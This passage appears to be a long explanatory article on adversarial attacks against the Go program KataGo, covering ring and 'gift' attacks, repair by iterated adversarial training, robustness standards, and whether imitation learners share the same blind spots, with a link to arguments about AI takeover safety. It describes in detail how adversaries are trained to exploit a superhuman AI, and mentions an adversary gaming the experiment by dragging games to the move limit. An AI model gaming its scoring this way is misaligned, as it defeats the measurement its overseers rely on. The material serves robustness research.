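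The adversary of the 16-layer transformer also succeeded on 13-by-13 boards, about the smallest size on which the original attack had worked against KataGo. If 16 layers were simply too few to analyze a large ring, the transformer should have done much better on small boards. Tseng and colleagues think a few more layers would not help, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

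According to *Vision transformer*, the experiment rules out convolutional networks as the root cause. It shows that a program can misread rings without one, but convolution could still make the faulty rule easier to learn. Attention lets distant stones influence each other directly, but training does not force the network to use this to count correctly. A transformer could instead learn to pass counts from patch to patch, or find another shortcut that fails on rings. The result weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, but not the part about rare data.

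### A network that combines both types

A second experiment found that the choice of network can make a large difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024; presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025) introduced ResTNet, a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer blocks. For 19-by-19 Go, the paper compared a version with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks to a network with ten convolutional blocks.

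Both networks learned from 1 million games between strong amateurs, ranked 7 to 9 dan on the Go platform Tygem. Neither trained by self-play on the full-size board, which would have been too expensive. (The team did use self-play for 9-by-9 Go and for another board game, Hex, but it did not run the ring tests on those networks.)

| Test on the 19-by-19 board | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
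| Error in predicting who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games in which the cyclic adversary's attack succeeded | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Correct predictions about ladders | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Wins against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

A ladder is a chase in which one player's stones zigzag across the board, so whether they escape can depend on a stone far away. ResTNet's better results on both ladders and rings suggest that attention helps with long-range patterns in general.

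The first row comes from 24 games with rings that Wang and colleagues had published. Ju and colleagues had each network predict the owner of each point near the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and averaged the squared errors. A confident prediction of the wrong owner scores 4, and a prediction of 0, which favors neither player, scores 1. ResTNet's average of 1.07 is therefore no better than predicting 0 for every point. The convolutional network did much worse. In 11 of the 24 games its error was above 3.5, which means it predicted the wrong owner of the stones with near certainty.

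For the second row, each network played 30 games from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. ResTNet did better in every opening, but the adversary's success rate against it still ranged from 0% to 50%. The experiment did not include a new adversary trained against ResTNet. Training against Tseng and colleagues' transformer improved the adversary's results from rare wins to reliable ones.

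### Self-play or rare cases in general

Convolution is no longer a sufficient explanation, and Tseng and colleagues name two remaining candidates, AlphaZero-style training and deep learning more generally. They lean toward the first, as does FAR AI's *Beyond the Board*. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so if it doesn't learn to attack rings, it won't learn to defend them either.

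The transformer's loss to Li supports this explanation. Li chose the Flying Dagger, and the transformer had never trained on the hand-picked positions that taught KataGo to handle this opening. It made mistakes in the opening and never caught up. It won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid the pattern. Two very different types of network developed the same weakness in an opening that people had studied in depth but self-play explores too little.

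Rings are different because they are also rare in games between people. The convolutional network in Ju and colleagues' experiment was trained only on human games, yet it misread rings with great confidence, so self-play is not necessary for the error. That network was much weaker than KataGo, and some of its losses from the 24 openings may have come from ordinary bad play. But this does not easily explain why it predicted the wrong owner so confidently when the game was almost over.

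The more general explanation fits all these results best. A network learns a rule that works on nearly all of its training data but fails on a type of position that the data hardly contains. Self-play can produce data with this gap, and a large collection of human games can have it too. The type of network affects how easy the faulty rule is to learn and how badly it fails.

These causes can reinforce each other. In the discussion with Wu, a commenter imagined a network that cannot recognize rings in general. If an adversary builds rings in the top left corner, the network might learn to play carefully there without fixing the general flaw. The adversary could then switch to the top right, where the network would adapt again but lose what it had learned about the top left, and the cycle could continue around the board. On this view, more training against rings would fix particular versions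 of the attack while leaving others open. KataGo's developers and Tseng and colleagues have both tested how much such training helps.

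## December 2022 to 2026: attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo began training on ring positions in December 2022, a month after Wang and colleagues published their first attack. Tseng and colleagues later tested how well this training worked and tried a more intensive repair, in the same study that produced the vision transformer. Since nobody expects a Go program to play perfectly, they first had to define success.

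### Three standards of robustness

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if it never makes a decisive blunder that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid. In their full definition, an observer who knows how the game will go can hand some of the program's decisions to a human. The program fails if at any point the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

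Because the observer chooses when the human takes over, the human does not have to be the better player overall or sense when the program is about to make a mistake. The word "consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "intentionally" rules out good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can disarm a trap by accident. The definition also has to specify the opponents, since someone could always invent an absurd one, such as a perfect player who resigns whenever a human takes over.

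None of the programs in the study met this standard. In the ring attacks, an amateur who took over in time could capture the small group inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues think this would work almost every time.

Their next standard is the cost of training an attacker. For a victim π with a fixed amount of computation per move, they define

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\sigma}\,\{\,C(\sigma) : \sigma \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

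Here C(σ) is the computation needed to train the adversary σ, which may not use more computation per move than the victim. Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment gives only an upper bound. For instance, one adversary won 75% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network after 3,671 days of training on a V100 graphics processor. R₀.₂₅ for that network is therefore at most 3,671 days, about 9% of the 41,511 days used to train the network itself. An attacker who could read the weights would reach a 50% win rate without any training by copying the program, so the measure is useful only when the attacker lacks that access.

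The third standard, which the researchers consider more speculative, is that a program should be able to correct its mistakes by searching more. They measured how fast the victim's win rate against the adversary rises as its visits increase, and compared this with the rise against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If the victim needs much more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, then searching more is an inefficient way to correct that weakness.

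### Ring positions in KataGo's training

David Wu tried to repair the weakness by starting some of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08%, from hand-written ring positions. KataGo then plays both sides, and the network learns from what happens to the ring. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of rings that KataGo misjudged. KataGo already used this method to cover other gaps in self-play, including the Flying Dagger opening. According to Tseng and colleagues, about 14% of its games start from positions that rarely come up in ordinary self-play.

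The repair worked against the original adversary, though the adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million more training steps. *Early adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's project website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat this adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search. The unrepaired network had lost every such game.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

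Tseng and colleagues first trained this newer adversary further over several months, against new versions of KataGo as they came out. The resulting adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, after the researchers had told Wu about the attack, KataGo's training began to include positions from it. The same adversary won only 3% of its games against the May 2024 network.

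The researchers returned to the May 2023 adversary and trained it against the May 2024 network. This time it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

| KataGo network | Win rate of the adversary trained against it, 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search | Adversary's total training (V100 days) | Share of KataGo's training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, before the repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 2,223 | 10% |
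| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% |

(The first share is lower than the 14% in the original paper because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

Both KataGo and the adversaries changed after May 2023, so the rising win rates do not show that KataGo became easier to attack. The last adversary won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%. The later attack was therefore better, and it would already have worked before the February 2024 update.

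Each training total includes the training of the adversary that the run started from. The additional training took about 1,155 days for the May 2023 attack, 1,098 for the December 2023 attack and 293 for the May 2024 attack, which was still improving when the researchers stopped. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attack took longer because its curriculum was long and because it happened to settle on a narrow type of ring that was hard to improve. Someone who already has a working attack can find the next one with much less training than someone starting from nothing.

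The December adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring. The researchers think the retraining had narrowed the range of attacks that worked reliably. The May 2024 adversary made larger, elongated rings.

Kellin Pelrine learned both attacks and used them by hand against the December 2023 network. With the narrower attack, Pelrine failed more than 20 times before beating KataGo at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project website, the main difficulty was keeping KataGo from detecting the danger near the end. In the winning game, Pelrine's decisive threat also captured a valuable string of stones attached to the ring. KataGo gave up those stones, apparently because its search showed that connecting them would lose everything, but then missed its last chance to save the rest. The attack with the larger ring was much easier, and Pelrine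 won on the third try against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Training from a successful ring adversary tends to produce more ring attacks, so Tseng and colleagues looked for other weaknesses by starting another run from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned ring attacks. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, a level at which they consider the network clearly superhuman. Training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

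During training, this adversary first exploited a loophole in the experiment by dragging out ko fights until the game reached the move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. At one stage 59% of games ended this way. The researchers reduced the share to 22% by counting these games as losses, then to zero by penalizing them more heavily than any ordinary loss.

The strategy it eventually learned relies on the superko rule, which extends the ko rule by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. In this invented example from the bottom left corner, the adversary's group (X) has one eye elsewhere and will die unless it gets another one here:

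```
X X O O
. O . O
```

KataGo (O) has no reason to play in this corner. In the gift attack, it does so anyway, and the bottom row changes as follows:

```
. O . O     before the gift
O O . O     KataGo adds a stone in the corner
. . X O     the adversary captures both stones
. O . O     KataGo wants to recapture, but this repeats the first row
. X X O     the adversary plays there instead and has its second eye
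```

The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would restore the position before the gift. Some versions of the rule allow it because they also depend on whose turn it is, but KataGo would still gain nothing from the exchange. KataGo could get around the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary had to answer, which would change the board. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few such threats.

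In one game in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first made the mistake of offering two stones on move 206, when this was still harmless. On move 344, the same mistake brought a large dead group back to life. KataGo was apparently still ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the other side of the board on move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

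The error is surprising because KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its input marks the moves they forbid. In the forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one commenter suggested that the attack pushes the loss too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Wu disagreed, because the sequence takes only two or three moves. Both the policy and value networks misjudge it.

Wu's explanation is that the type of superko rule almost never affects which move is best. Similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, but the order of moves usually makes the gift harmless. When Wu tested the network on positions from the attack, its predictions did not change with the superko rule, which suggests it had learned to ignore the rule. If so, the cause resembles the one suggested for rings, although the gift attack does not involve a ring.

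Search counters the gift attack more easily than a ring attack because the gift sequence is so short. Pelrine carried out the gift attack by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo did not offer the stones. Retraining also worked. After KataGo's training started including positions from the attack, the adversary won none of its 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

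### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues started their own repair with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new version of KataGo. KataGo played full games against the adversary, so nobody had to write ring positions by hand.

Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general strength. KataGo learned from both players' moves in self-play, but only from its own moves against the adversary. Self-play therefore supplied this share of the training data:

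$$\frac{2 \times 0.82}{2 \times 0.82 + 0.18} \approx 0.90$$

The researchers chose 90% after preliminary tests. With 80% or less, KataGo often became much weaker at normal Go, and with 95% or more it was slower to learn how to beat the adversary.

With each defense, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. The researchers attribute this partly to their training data, which still contained games from all previous rounds. However, KataGo rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries were poor Go players, and it remained vulnerable when it used only a few visits.

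Over nine rounds, the attacks used 5,114 V100 days of computation, about 18 times the 282 used for the defenses. To save computation, the researchers trained some later adversaries only against versions of KataGo with very little search. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight, for example, never trained against KataGo at more than 32 visits, and they did poorly against it at 16 or more. The next defense then had only a weak attack to learn from, so a larger budget might have produced a more robust program.

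After longer training, the ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, took 26% as much computation as KataGo's. It also beat every previous version of KataGo, which suggests that the versions with weak attackers had not really been more robust.

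All nine adversaries captured rings, but in different ways. The first built a small living group inside the ring, and the second a very large one. Those in rounds four to six first claimed territory and let KataGo invade it. The invasion cut off a group, which KataGo later surrounded. The seventh and eighth used ko fights inside the ring, and the ninth usually built a diamond of four stones. Tseng and colleagues think that a person who knew how to stop one attack would almost certainly know how to stop them all.

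A real attacker would probably not have access to all the intermediate versions of KataGo, so the researchers trained a separate adversary against the final version, starting from the early checkpoint they had used for the gift attack. It learned another ring attack, which they named after "atari", the Go term for a group with only one liberty left. The adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, so KataGo could capture them at any time.

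This adversary gets KataGo to include "bamboo joints" in its ring. A bamboo joint is two parallel pairs of stones with two empty points between them. It is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays on one point, the owner can play on the other. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project website, describes a game in which the adversary surrounded the ring and then threatened to split the joints. KataGo connected them on moves 218 and 220, using up its own liberties. After KataGo made another mistake on move 222, the adversary captured the whole ring.

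The atari adversary, trained with about 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another new adversary, which started from the original ring attack and passes on its first few turns, had a similar drop, from 91% to 5%.

These results show that the repair helped when KataGo searched heavily, since the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the unrepaired program at 4,096 visits. But at 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games after 500 V100 days of training. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit the unrepaired KataGo.

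The repaired KataGo was still vulnerable at 4,096 visits, where the ninth adversary won 59% of games. The 4% means only that one training run failed to find an attack that worked at that level. Such failures are hard to interpret, because the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

The repaired KataGo was also weaker than the original in head-to-head play. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of the games, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Some of this loss may come from other changes, since the researchers trained under a single set of rules and turned off many of KataGo's usual self-play features.

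### What the repairs achieved

Both repairs protected KataGo well against attacks it had trained on, and they took little compute. None of the nine defenses used more than 85 V100 GPU-days. An attacker who keeps using the same method will therefore soon fail against a developer who can collect the attacker's games and retrain.

Against an attacker who can adapt, the repairs mainly increased the training compute needed for attacks that work against heavy search. The ring adversaries that beat KataGo's official retrained networks all took more compute than the original adversary, but their share of KataGo's own training compute stayed between 9% and 13% because KataGo had also kept training. The nine-round repair raised the share to 26% for the only attack that still worked at high search. Attacks that work only at lower levels of search could take less compute than the original adversary.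 The gift adversary, for example, took 1,865 V100 days, compared with 2,223 for the original.

The repaired programs failed all three standards. They still made blunders that people could easily avoid, and beating them took much less computation than KataGo's training had used. The strongest adversaries remained dangerous at levels of search where KataGo would easily beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. The gift and atari attacks lost their effect as search increased, so whether a program meets the third standard depends on which attacks researchers have found.

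### Many weaknesses or one failure to generalize

Tseng and colleagues see the contest as evidence that KataGo learns to defend against one type of ring without learning the principle that would protect it from the others. Human players can usually grasp that principle after a few examples.

Wu thinks the particular variants mean little, because the number of possible ring fights is enormous. The ring can be large or small, and it may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and there may be a ko or even another ring inside the first. Each group can also have a different number of liberties. To illustrate with invented numbers, five sizes of ring, three types of eye, three states of the inner group and ten possible liberty counts for each of three groups give

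$$5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 10^3 = 45{,}000$$

combinations. An adversary that finds one working combination has little reason to look for others, so the one it finds may be mostly a matter of chance.

The experiments support Wu's view that there are many separate weaknesses. The attack on the May 2024 network also beat older networks, and the ninth adversary beat every earlier version of the repaired program. The older versions already had these weaknesses, but no previous adversary had happened to find them.

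But Wu's explanation also depends on KataGo failing to generalize. Ordinary capturing races have a huge number of variations too, and KataGo plays them very well because self-play explores them, but it does not transfer enough of that knowledge to rings. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the example of a common rule that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail for rings such as the two-headed dragon, but people usually understand the exception once somebody explains it.

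The remaining disagreement is about how much a new variant of the attack should count against a repair. One more rare failure matters little when judging whether KataGo's analysis of ordinary games is reliable, but a determined attacker needs only one failure that can be triggered reliably to defeat a system.

It is also unclear whether more examples would solve the problem. In the nine-round repair, the share of games involving the adversary was more than 200 times the share that KataGo first devoted to ring positions, yet the next variant still worked. But those games came from one adversary at a time, and each adversary tended to repeat the same method. A large number of similar examples was therefore not enough, but a more varied collection might be.

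Wu trained a version of KataGo on a famous Go problem from the early 1700s, problem 120 of the collection *Igo Hatsuyōron*. More than a dozen stones are in atari, but capturing them at the wrong moment loses the larger fight. Wu told Go Magic that ordinary networks were basically hopeless at this problem. After about half a week of training on games that all started from this position, this version found promising moves that Wu had not seen in earlier human analysis. This suggests that the networks can learn very unusual fights if they are trained on enough examples. But a developer has to know which fights to include, and an attacker can choose one that the developer missed.

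### Repairs that nobody has tested on a strong Go program

Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways to improve this kind of training. One is to find attacks with less computation, since finding them was the most computationally intensive part of the nine-round repair. For instance, researchers could provoke errors by directly altering the numbers inside the victim's network instead of searching for a sequence of legal moves that has the same effect. The other is to develop training methods that let a program learn more from each attack.

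They also propose replacing ordinary self-play with Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which maintains a growing population of strategies. At each step it calculates how to mix the existing strategies and trains a new one as an approximate best response to the mixture. A ring attack that beat the current mixture could then join the population, and later strategies would have to cope with it. But the method has to find the attack first. Training a population can also take a lot of compute, as Czempin and Gleave found with simpler games.

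DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, changes the learning process so that it settles toward an equilibrium instead of cycling between strategies. Tseng and colleagues point out that Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's, so size alone should not prevent using this method in Go. But an approximate equilibrium can contain large errors in positions that the program rarely sees in training.

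Another option is to let the victim keep learning while it is in use. In the attacks described so far, the victim did not learn from its losses while the adversary trained against it. A program that regularly retrained on its losses could make each attack short-lived, and this might be practical because the defenses in the nine-round repair took little compute. The program would still lose some games before it adapted, and such failures matter much more in a safety-critical system than in Go.

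### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers had just introduced a larger and stronger type of network, but the researchers' modified software did not support it.

KataGo has changed considerably since then. According to its project log, version 1.16, released in April 2025, began recording additional training data for future research. Outside contributors supplied two strong new networks in March and April 2026. Version 1.17, released on July 29, 2026, was the first official version to support transformers, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. Self-play began switching to transformers in late August, after the release of version 1.18. By mid-September the developers thought that fixing the remaining training problems would make the new networks even stronger.

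No one appears to have published a test of the 2025 or 2026 networks against an adversary trained to beat them. Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026 was not such a test, because Shin played ordinary Go.

Earlier experiments leave the result of such a test uncertain. The transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues lost to a retrained ring adversary, but it was weaker than KataGo and had no special training on rings. The mixed network built by Ju and colleagues was never tested against an adversary trained against it. KataGo's transformers could benefit from both their design and years of work on ring positions, but nobody has measured the combined effect.

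In an undated interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved and expects some rare combinations to keep fooling it.

KataGo's official ratings cannot show whether this is still true of the transformers, because the ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but a blind spot that all the networks share and none has learned to exploit will not affect the ratings.

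## Would a program trained to imitate people share these blind spots?

KataGo learned from games against itself, whereas an imitator learns from games between people to predict and reproduce human moves. Some expect imitators to be safer than agents trained to win, because they should only do what people would do. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make this case for much more capable systems in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced imitator very probably would not take control of humanity and let it die out, because that would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Their argument relies on the imitation being good in unusual situations as well as common ones, which researchers can examine on a small scale in Go.

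KataGo's weakness suggests that imitators should also misjudge large rings, and probably other rare positions that nobody has identified yet. Training measures average accuracy, so a network loses almost nothing by getting a rare type of position wrong, and large rings are rare in human games too. Imitators also use the same kinds of network, which could learn the same faulty rule. Each of these premises is open to objections.

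### What a rare position adds to the error

Suppose that one game in 1,000 contains a ring in real danger, and that the danger matters for 20 of that game's 200 moves. Such positions then make up this share of the training data:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{20}{200} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Suppose also that people nearly always find the saving move. In imitation training, the error for a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move the person played. A network that gives the saving move a probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.01 has an error of 4.61. That difference of 4.5 is large for a single position, but if such positions are one in 10,000, it changes the average error by only 0.00045. A network would gain about as much by raising the probability of the recorded move from 50% to 50.02% everywhere.

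The flaw would also be nearly impossible to detect with the usual test of an imitator, the percentage of human moves it predicts. If a network predicts 55% of moves in general but none in the ring positions, its score falls by about 0.0055 percentage points. On a test set of a million positions, chance variation in the score is about nine times as large.

However, a large network might have the capacity to pick up even a small gain. KataGo's repair, which worked against the original adversary, began with ring positions in only one in 1,250 self-play games, close to the frequency assumed here. But David Wu had written those positions by hand, and the share later grew. Ordinary game records would contain fewer useful examples, mixed with rings that are safe for other reasons.

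### Rings in human games

In luigi's forum thread, Wu wrote that rings are so rare in professional games that it is hard to find enough natural examples to train on. Howard Landman, who has written about the theory of eyes in Go, likewise says that groups that live because of a loop are extremely rare in actual play, but not unknown.

The web page *False eyes and snakes* lists five professional games between 1967 and 2019 in which a group survived because it formed a ring. In the 2016 game between Kim Jiseok and Choi Cheolhan, White secured the ring with a single move. Black could not start a ko to break it, because White would have ended up capturing the black group inside.

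These games are usable examples, but not ideal ones. The ring survives in all five, which is also what a network that counts the same eye twice would predict. The moves could teach such a network more than the results, because in three of the games White had to add a stone to make the group live, and a network that already rated the ring as safe would be unlikely to predict that move.

The estimates of rarity are for professional games, but programs that imitate people often train on amateur games, which are much more numerous and may contain rings more often. Even if only one game in 1,000 had an endangered ring, a collection of ten million games would contain 10,000 examples, and a person can learn the principle from a handful.

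There may also be few human games in which one player leads by 100 points and still has to watch for a trap. The adversary usually falls hopelessly behind before it captures the ring, and a human player in that situation would often resign. A program trained to imitate people may therefore have little to copy in such positions.

### Learning from people instead of from a copy

The third premise is that similar networks will learn similar rules. To predict when a person will defend a group, a network has to judge whether the group is in danger. It could make that judgment with the same faulty count that Wu suspects in KataGo. Changing the type of network might reduce the problem, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained still lost to a ring attack. Imitators also commonly play without search, which could otherwise correct a bad first choice.

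The main objection is that self-play may have caused the weakness, as Tseng and colleagues suspect. An imitator doesn't train against a copy of itself, so it can't develop habits that way. It learns from many people with different styles, some of whom know how to handle a ring.

The data can also contain the right defensive move even if nobody captures a ring. A human who sees the danger early defends, and the imitator can copy that move without learning the reason for it.

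On the other hand, an imitator doesn't learn from seeing a mistake punished. If a player neglects a ring and loses it, training still pushes the imitator to copy the neglect. Human games also show only what people do, and few people would have given up most of the board for one enormous capture, at least before the ring attack became known.

The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on games between strong amateurs misjudged the ownership of rings with great confidence, which is evidence that human data are not enough protection. A program trained to imitate people would therefore plausibly share the blind spot about rings. The case is weaker for other blind spots, since some, such as the mistakes in the Flying Dagger opening, may come from habits that only self-play produces.

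### How small errors add up

Even without an adversary, an imitator with a low error rate in training may still play badly over a whole game. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's errors can compound, because its own moves affect which positions it meets next. One mistake can lead to unfamiliar positions where it makes more.

Let e be the rate at which the imitator errs in the positions that the expert meets, and T the number of moves it has to make. Each bad move costs at most 1. Ross and Bagnell's result is that the imitator's extra cost, compared with the expert's, is at most

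$$e \times T^2$$

For example, suppose e is 0.001 and T is 100. If mistakes had no effect on later positions, the imitator would make 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 mistakes per game on average. The bound allows 0.001 × 100² = 10, a hundred times as many.

The square comes from the moves that follow the first mistake. The chance of a first mistake at some point in the game is at most 10%. If all the risk falls on the opening move, all 100 moves go wrong 10% of the time, for an average of 10 bad moves per game. If the risk is spread evenly, the first mistake comes about halfway through on average and spoils about 50 moves, so the average is closer to 5.

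Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example with this kind of growth. In a simple version, a program has to write the same binary digit 100 times by copying its own last digit, and it copies wrongly once in 1,000 times. After one slip, every digit is wrong until the next slip. Their formula gives an expected 4.7 wrong digits, although the program's error rate when copying from a correct digit is only 0.1%.

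Go is probably more forgiving than this. Ross and colleagues also show that the total loss grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any single mistake with little further loss and e is the error rate in the positions the imitator itself reaches. Most slips in Go lose a few points and lead to positions that people understand. Failing to save a large ring is an exception, since no later move can make up for it.

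The theorem also counts any move that differs from the expert's as an error. People often disagree about the best move, so a program that imitates many players can differ from the recorded move without playing badly. For Go, e would have to mean something like the rate of moves that players of the imitated rank would not make, which is much harder to measure.

### Why the bound fails against an adversary

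Ross and Bagnell's bound describes one learner in a fixed environment. In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment, so an error rate calculated from games against ordinary opponents applies only to games against such opponents.

An imitator could play exactly like its human models except in the ring positions described above, where it always errs. If its error rate on human games is 1/10,000, the bound allows at most one extra mistake per 100-move game on average. Against an adversary that builds a ring in every game instead of one in 1,000, the error rate rises to 1 in 10, and a single error can lose the game. The imitator has not changed, and it still scores as well as before on human games.

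Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, prove a bound for two-player zero-sum games that takes this into account. In simplified form it is

$$\text{exploitability} \le C \times \frac{K}{\sqrt{N}}$$

N is the number of recorded games, and K depends on the size and length of the game. C measures how much more often some position arises when the opponent switches to a best response than in the experts' own games. If the adversary makes rings 1,000 times as common, C is around 1,000. The bound shrinks only with the square root of N, so getting the same guarantee as with a C of 1 would take a million times as many games.

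If the best response leads to positions that never occur in the data, C is infinite and the bound is useless. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for every algorithm that learns only from recorded games, there is some game in which its policies stay highly exploitable, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the rules. In their example, the experts play an equilibrium, so neither gains by deviating alone. Some positions arise only if both players deviate, so the experts' games contain no information about how to play them.

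Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) reach similar conclusions in *Matching Multiple Experts*. An imitator that copies the experts perfectly is as hard to exploit as they are if their games cover every possible situation, but if some situations are missing, even a perfect copy of the recorded behavior can be highly exploitable.

Another of their examples is close to the ring attack. The experts do reach every situation, but they reach one so late that it has almost no weight in the average. The imitator errs only there, so its measured error can be arbitrarily small. The opponent's best response is still to change its action at every turn to exploit that one mistake.

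One remedy is to keep asking the experts. Ross and colleagues let the imitator play, ask the expert for the right move in each position it reaches, and add the answers to the training data. An algorithm by Freihaut and colleagues does this while the imitator plays against a best response to itself, so that the questions cover the positions an adversary would create. The number of questions in their guarantee grows in proportion to the number of possible positions, which makes the guarantee impractical for Go, though the procedure might still help, as adversarial games helped KataGo.

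These proofs show that a program can imitate experts with low error and still have a serious weakness. They do not show that Go imitators have one, because the researchers designed the examples to be difficult. The proofs also assume that the experts play an equilibrium and therefore cannot be exploited, which is not true of human Go players.

### Why beating an imitator proves little

A perfect imitator of 5-kyu amateurs would lose to almost any dan-level player, because 5-kyu amateurs do. An adversary trained against it might win nearly every game by becoming a somewhat better ordinary player, which would not be surprising. The adversary's wins against KataGo were surprising because the same adversary lost to a novice.

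An adversary could also find a weakness that people share, and its win would then be evidence that the program imitates people well. Go has many trick plays that regularly catch players below a certain rank, and a program that faithfully imitates those players should fall for them as often as they do.

A better sign of a blind spot is a decisive blunder that people of the imitated rank would not make. KataGo made this kind of blunder when it failed to save its ring in the game that Kellin Pelrine analyzed for FAR AI. The criterion is close to the human-robust standard, except that the human has to match the rank the program imitates.

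### A proposed test

An experiment could look for such blunders directly. The following design is a proposal, not a description of published work.

1. Train an adversary by victim-play against a frozen imitator of one rank, such as 1 dan.
2. From the games the adversary wins, collect the positions in which the imitator made its decisive mistake.
3. Mix them with positions from ordinary games between 1-dan players.
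4. Show the mixture to 1-dan players, with the earlier moves and a normal time limit, and record their choices.
5. Compare how often the people and the imitator choose a losing move in each set.

The imitator should sample its moves from its predicted probabilities. If it always played the most probable move, it would respond identically every time, and the adversary could win by memorizing a single winning game. For the comparison, the experimenters should add up the probabilities the imitator gives to all the losing moves, instead of counting the move it played. They selected these positions because the imitator had blundered there, so counting that blunder again would exaggerate its error rate.

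The human players should not know that a position contains a trap, and each should see only a few of the adversary's positions so that they learn less from one to the next. If 200 players each saw four out of 40, each position would get 20 answers. The experimenters would also need a reliable way to tell which moves lose. They could not rely on KataGo alone, since it might misjudge the same positions, but strong human players could check the answers by playing out the fights.

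These invented rates of decisive blunders illustrate four possible results:

| Result | Imitator, ordinary positions | People, ordinary positions | Imitator, adversary's positions | People, adversary's positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind spot | 5% | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Weakness that people share | 5% | 5% | 80% | 75% |
| Adversary is simply stronger | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Poor imitation in general | 25% | 5% | 40% | 10% |

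The first result would show that an imitator can match people in ordinary games and still fail in positions where people would not. If those positions involved rings, the result would support the view that the rarity of such positions in training data, and not self-play alone, causes the weakness. A different kind of blunder would show that imitators have blind spots, but not that they share KataGo's. Either failure would be a small counterexample to an assumption Cohen and Hutter partly rely on, that good imitation carries over to unusual situations.

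If people blundered about as often as the imitator, the imitation would be accurate and the adversary would have revealed something about human play. The third pattern would mean that the adversary wins mostly through many small advantages, which reveals little about blind spots. The fourth would mean that the imitator needs better training before the test can be very informative.

The adversary might also never win. As with the attacks on the repaired KataGo, one failed training run would be weak evidence of safety, so the experimenters would need several long runs from different starting points.

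## 2016 to 2026: what experiments on imitators of human play show

Nobody appears to have published the test proposed in the previous section, in which people face the positions where an adversary made an imitator blunder. Researchers have measured how closely imitators match human play in Go and chess, and have trained opponents against imitators in the board game Diplomacy and in simple choice tasks. They then tried the attack on people only in the choice tasks.

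### Go networks trained on human games

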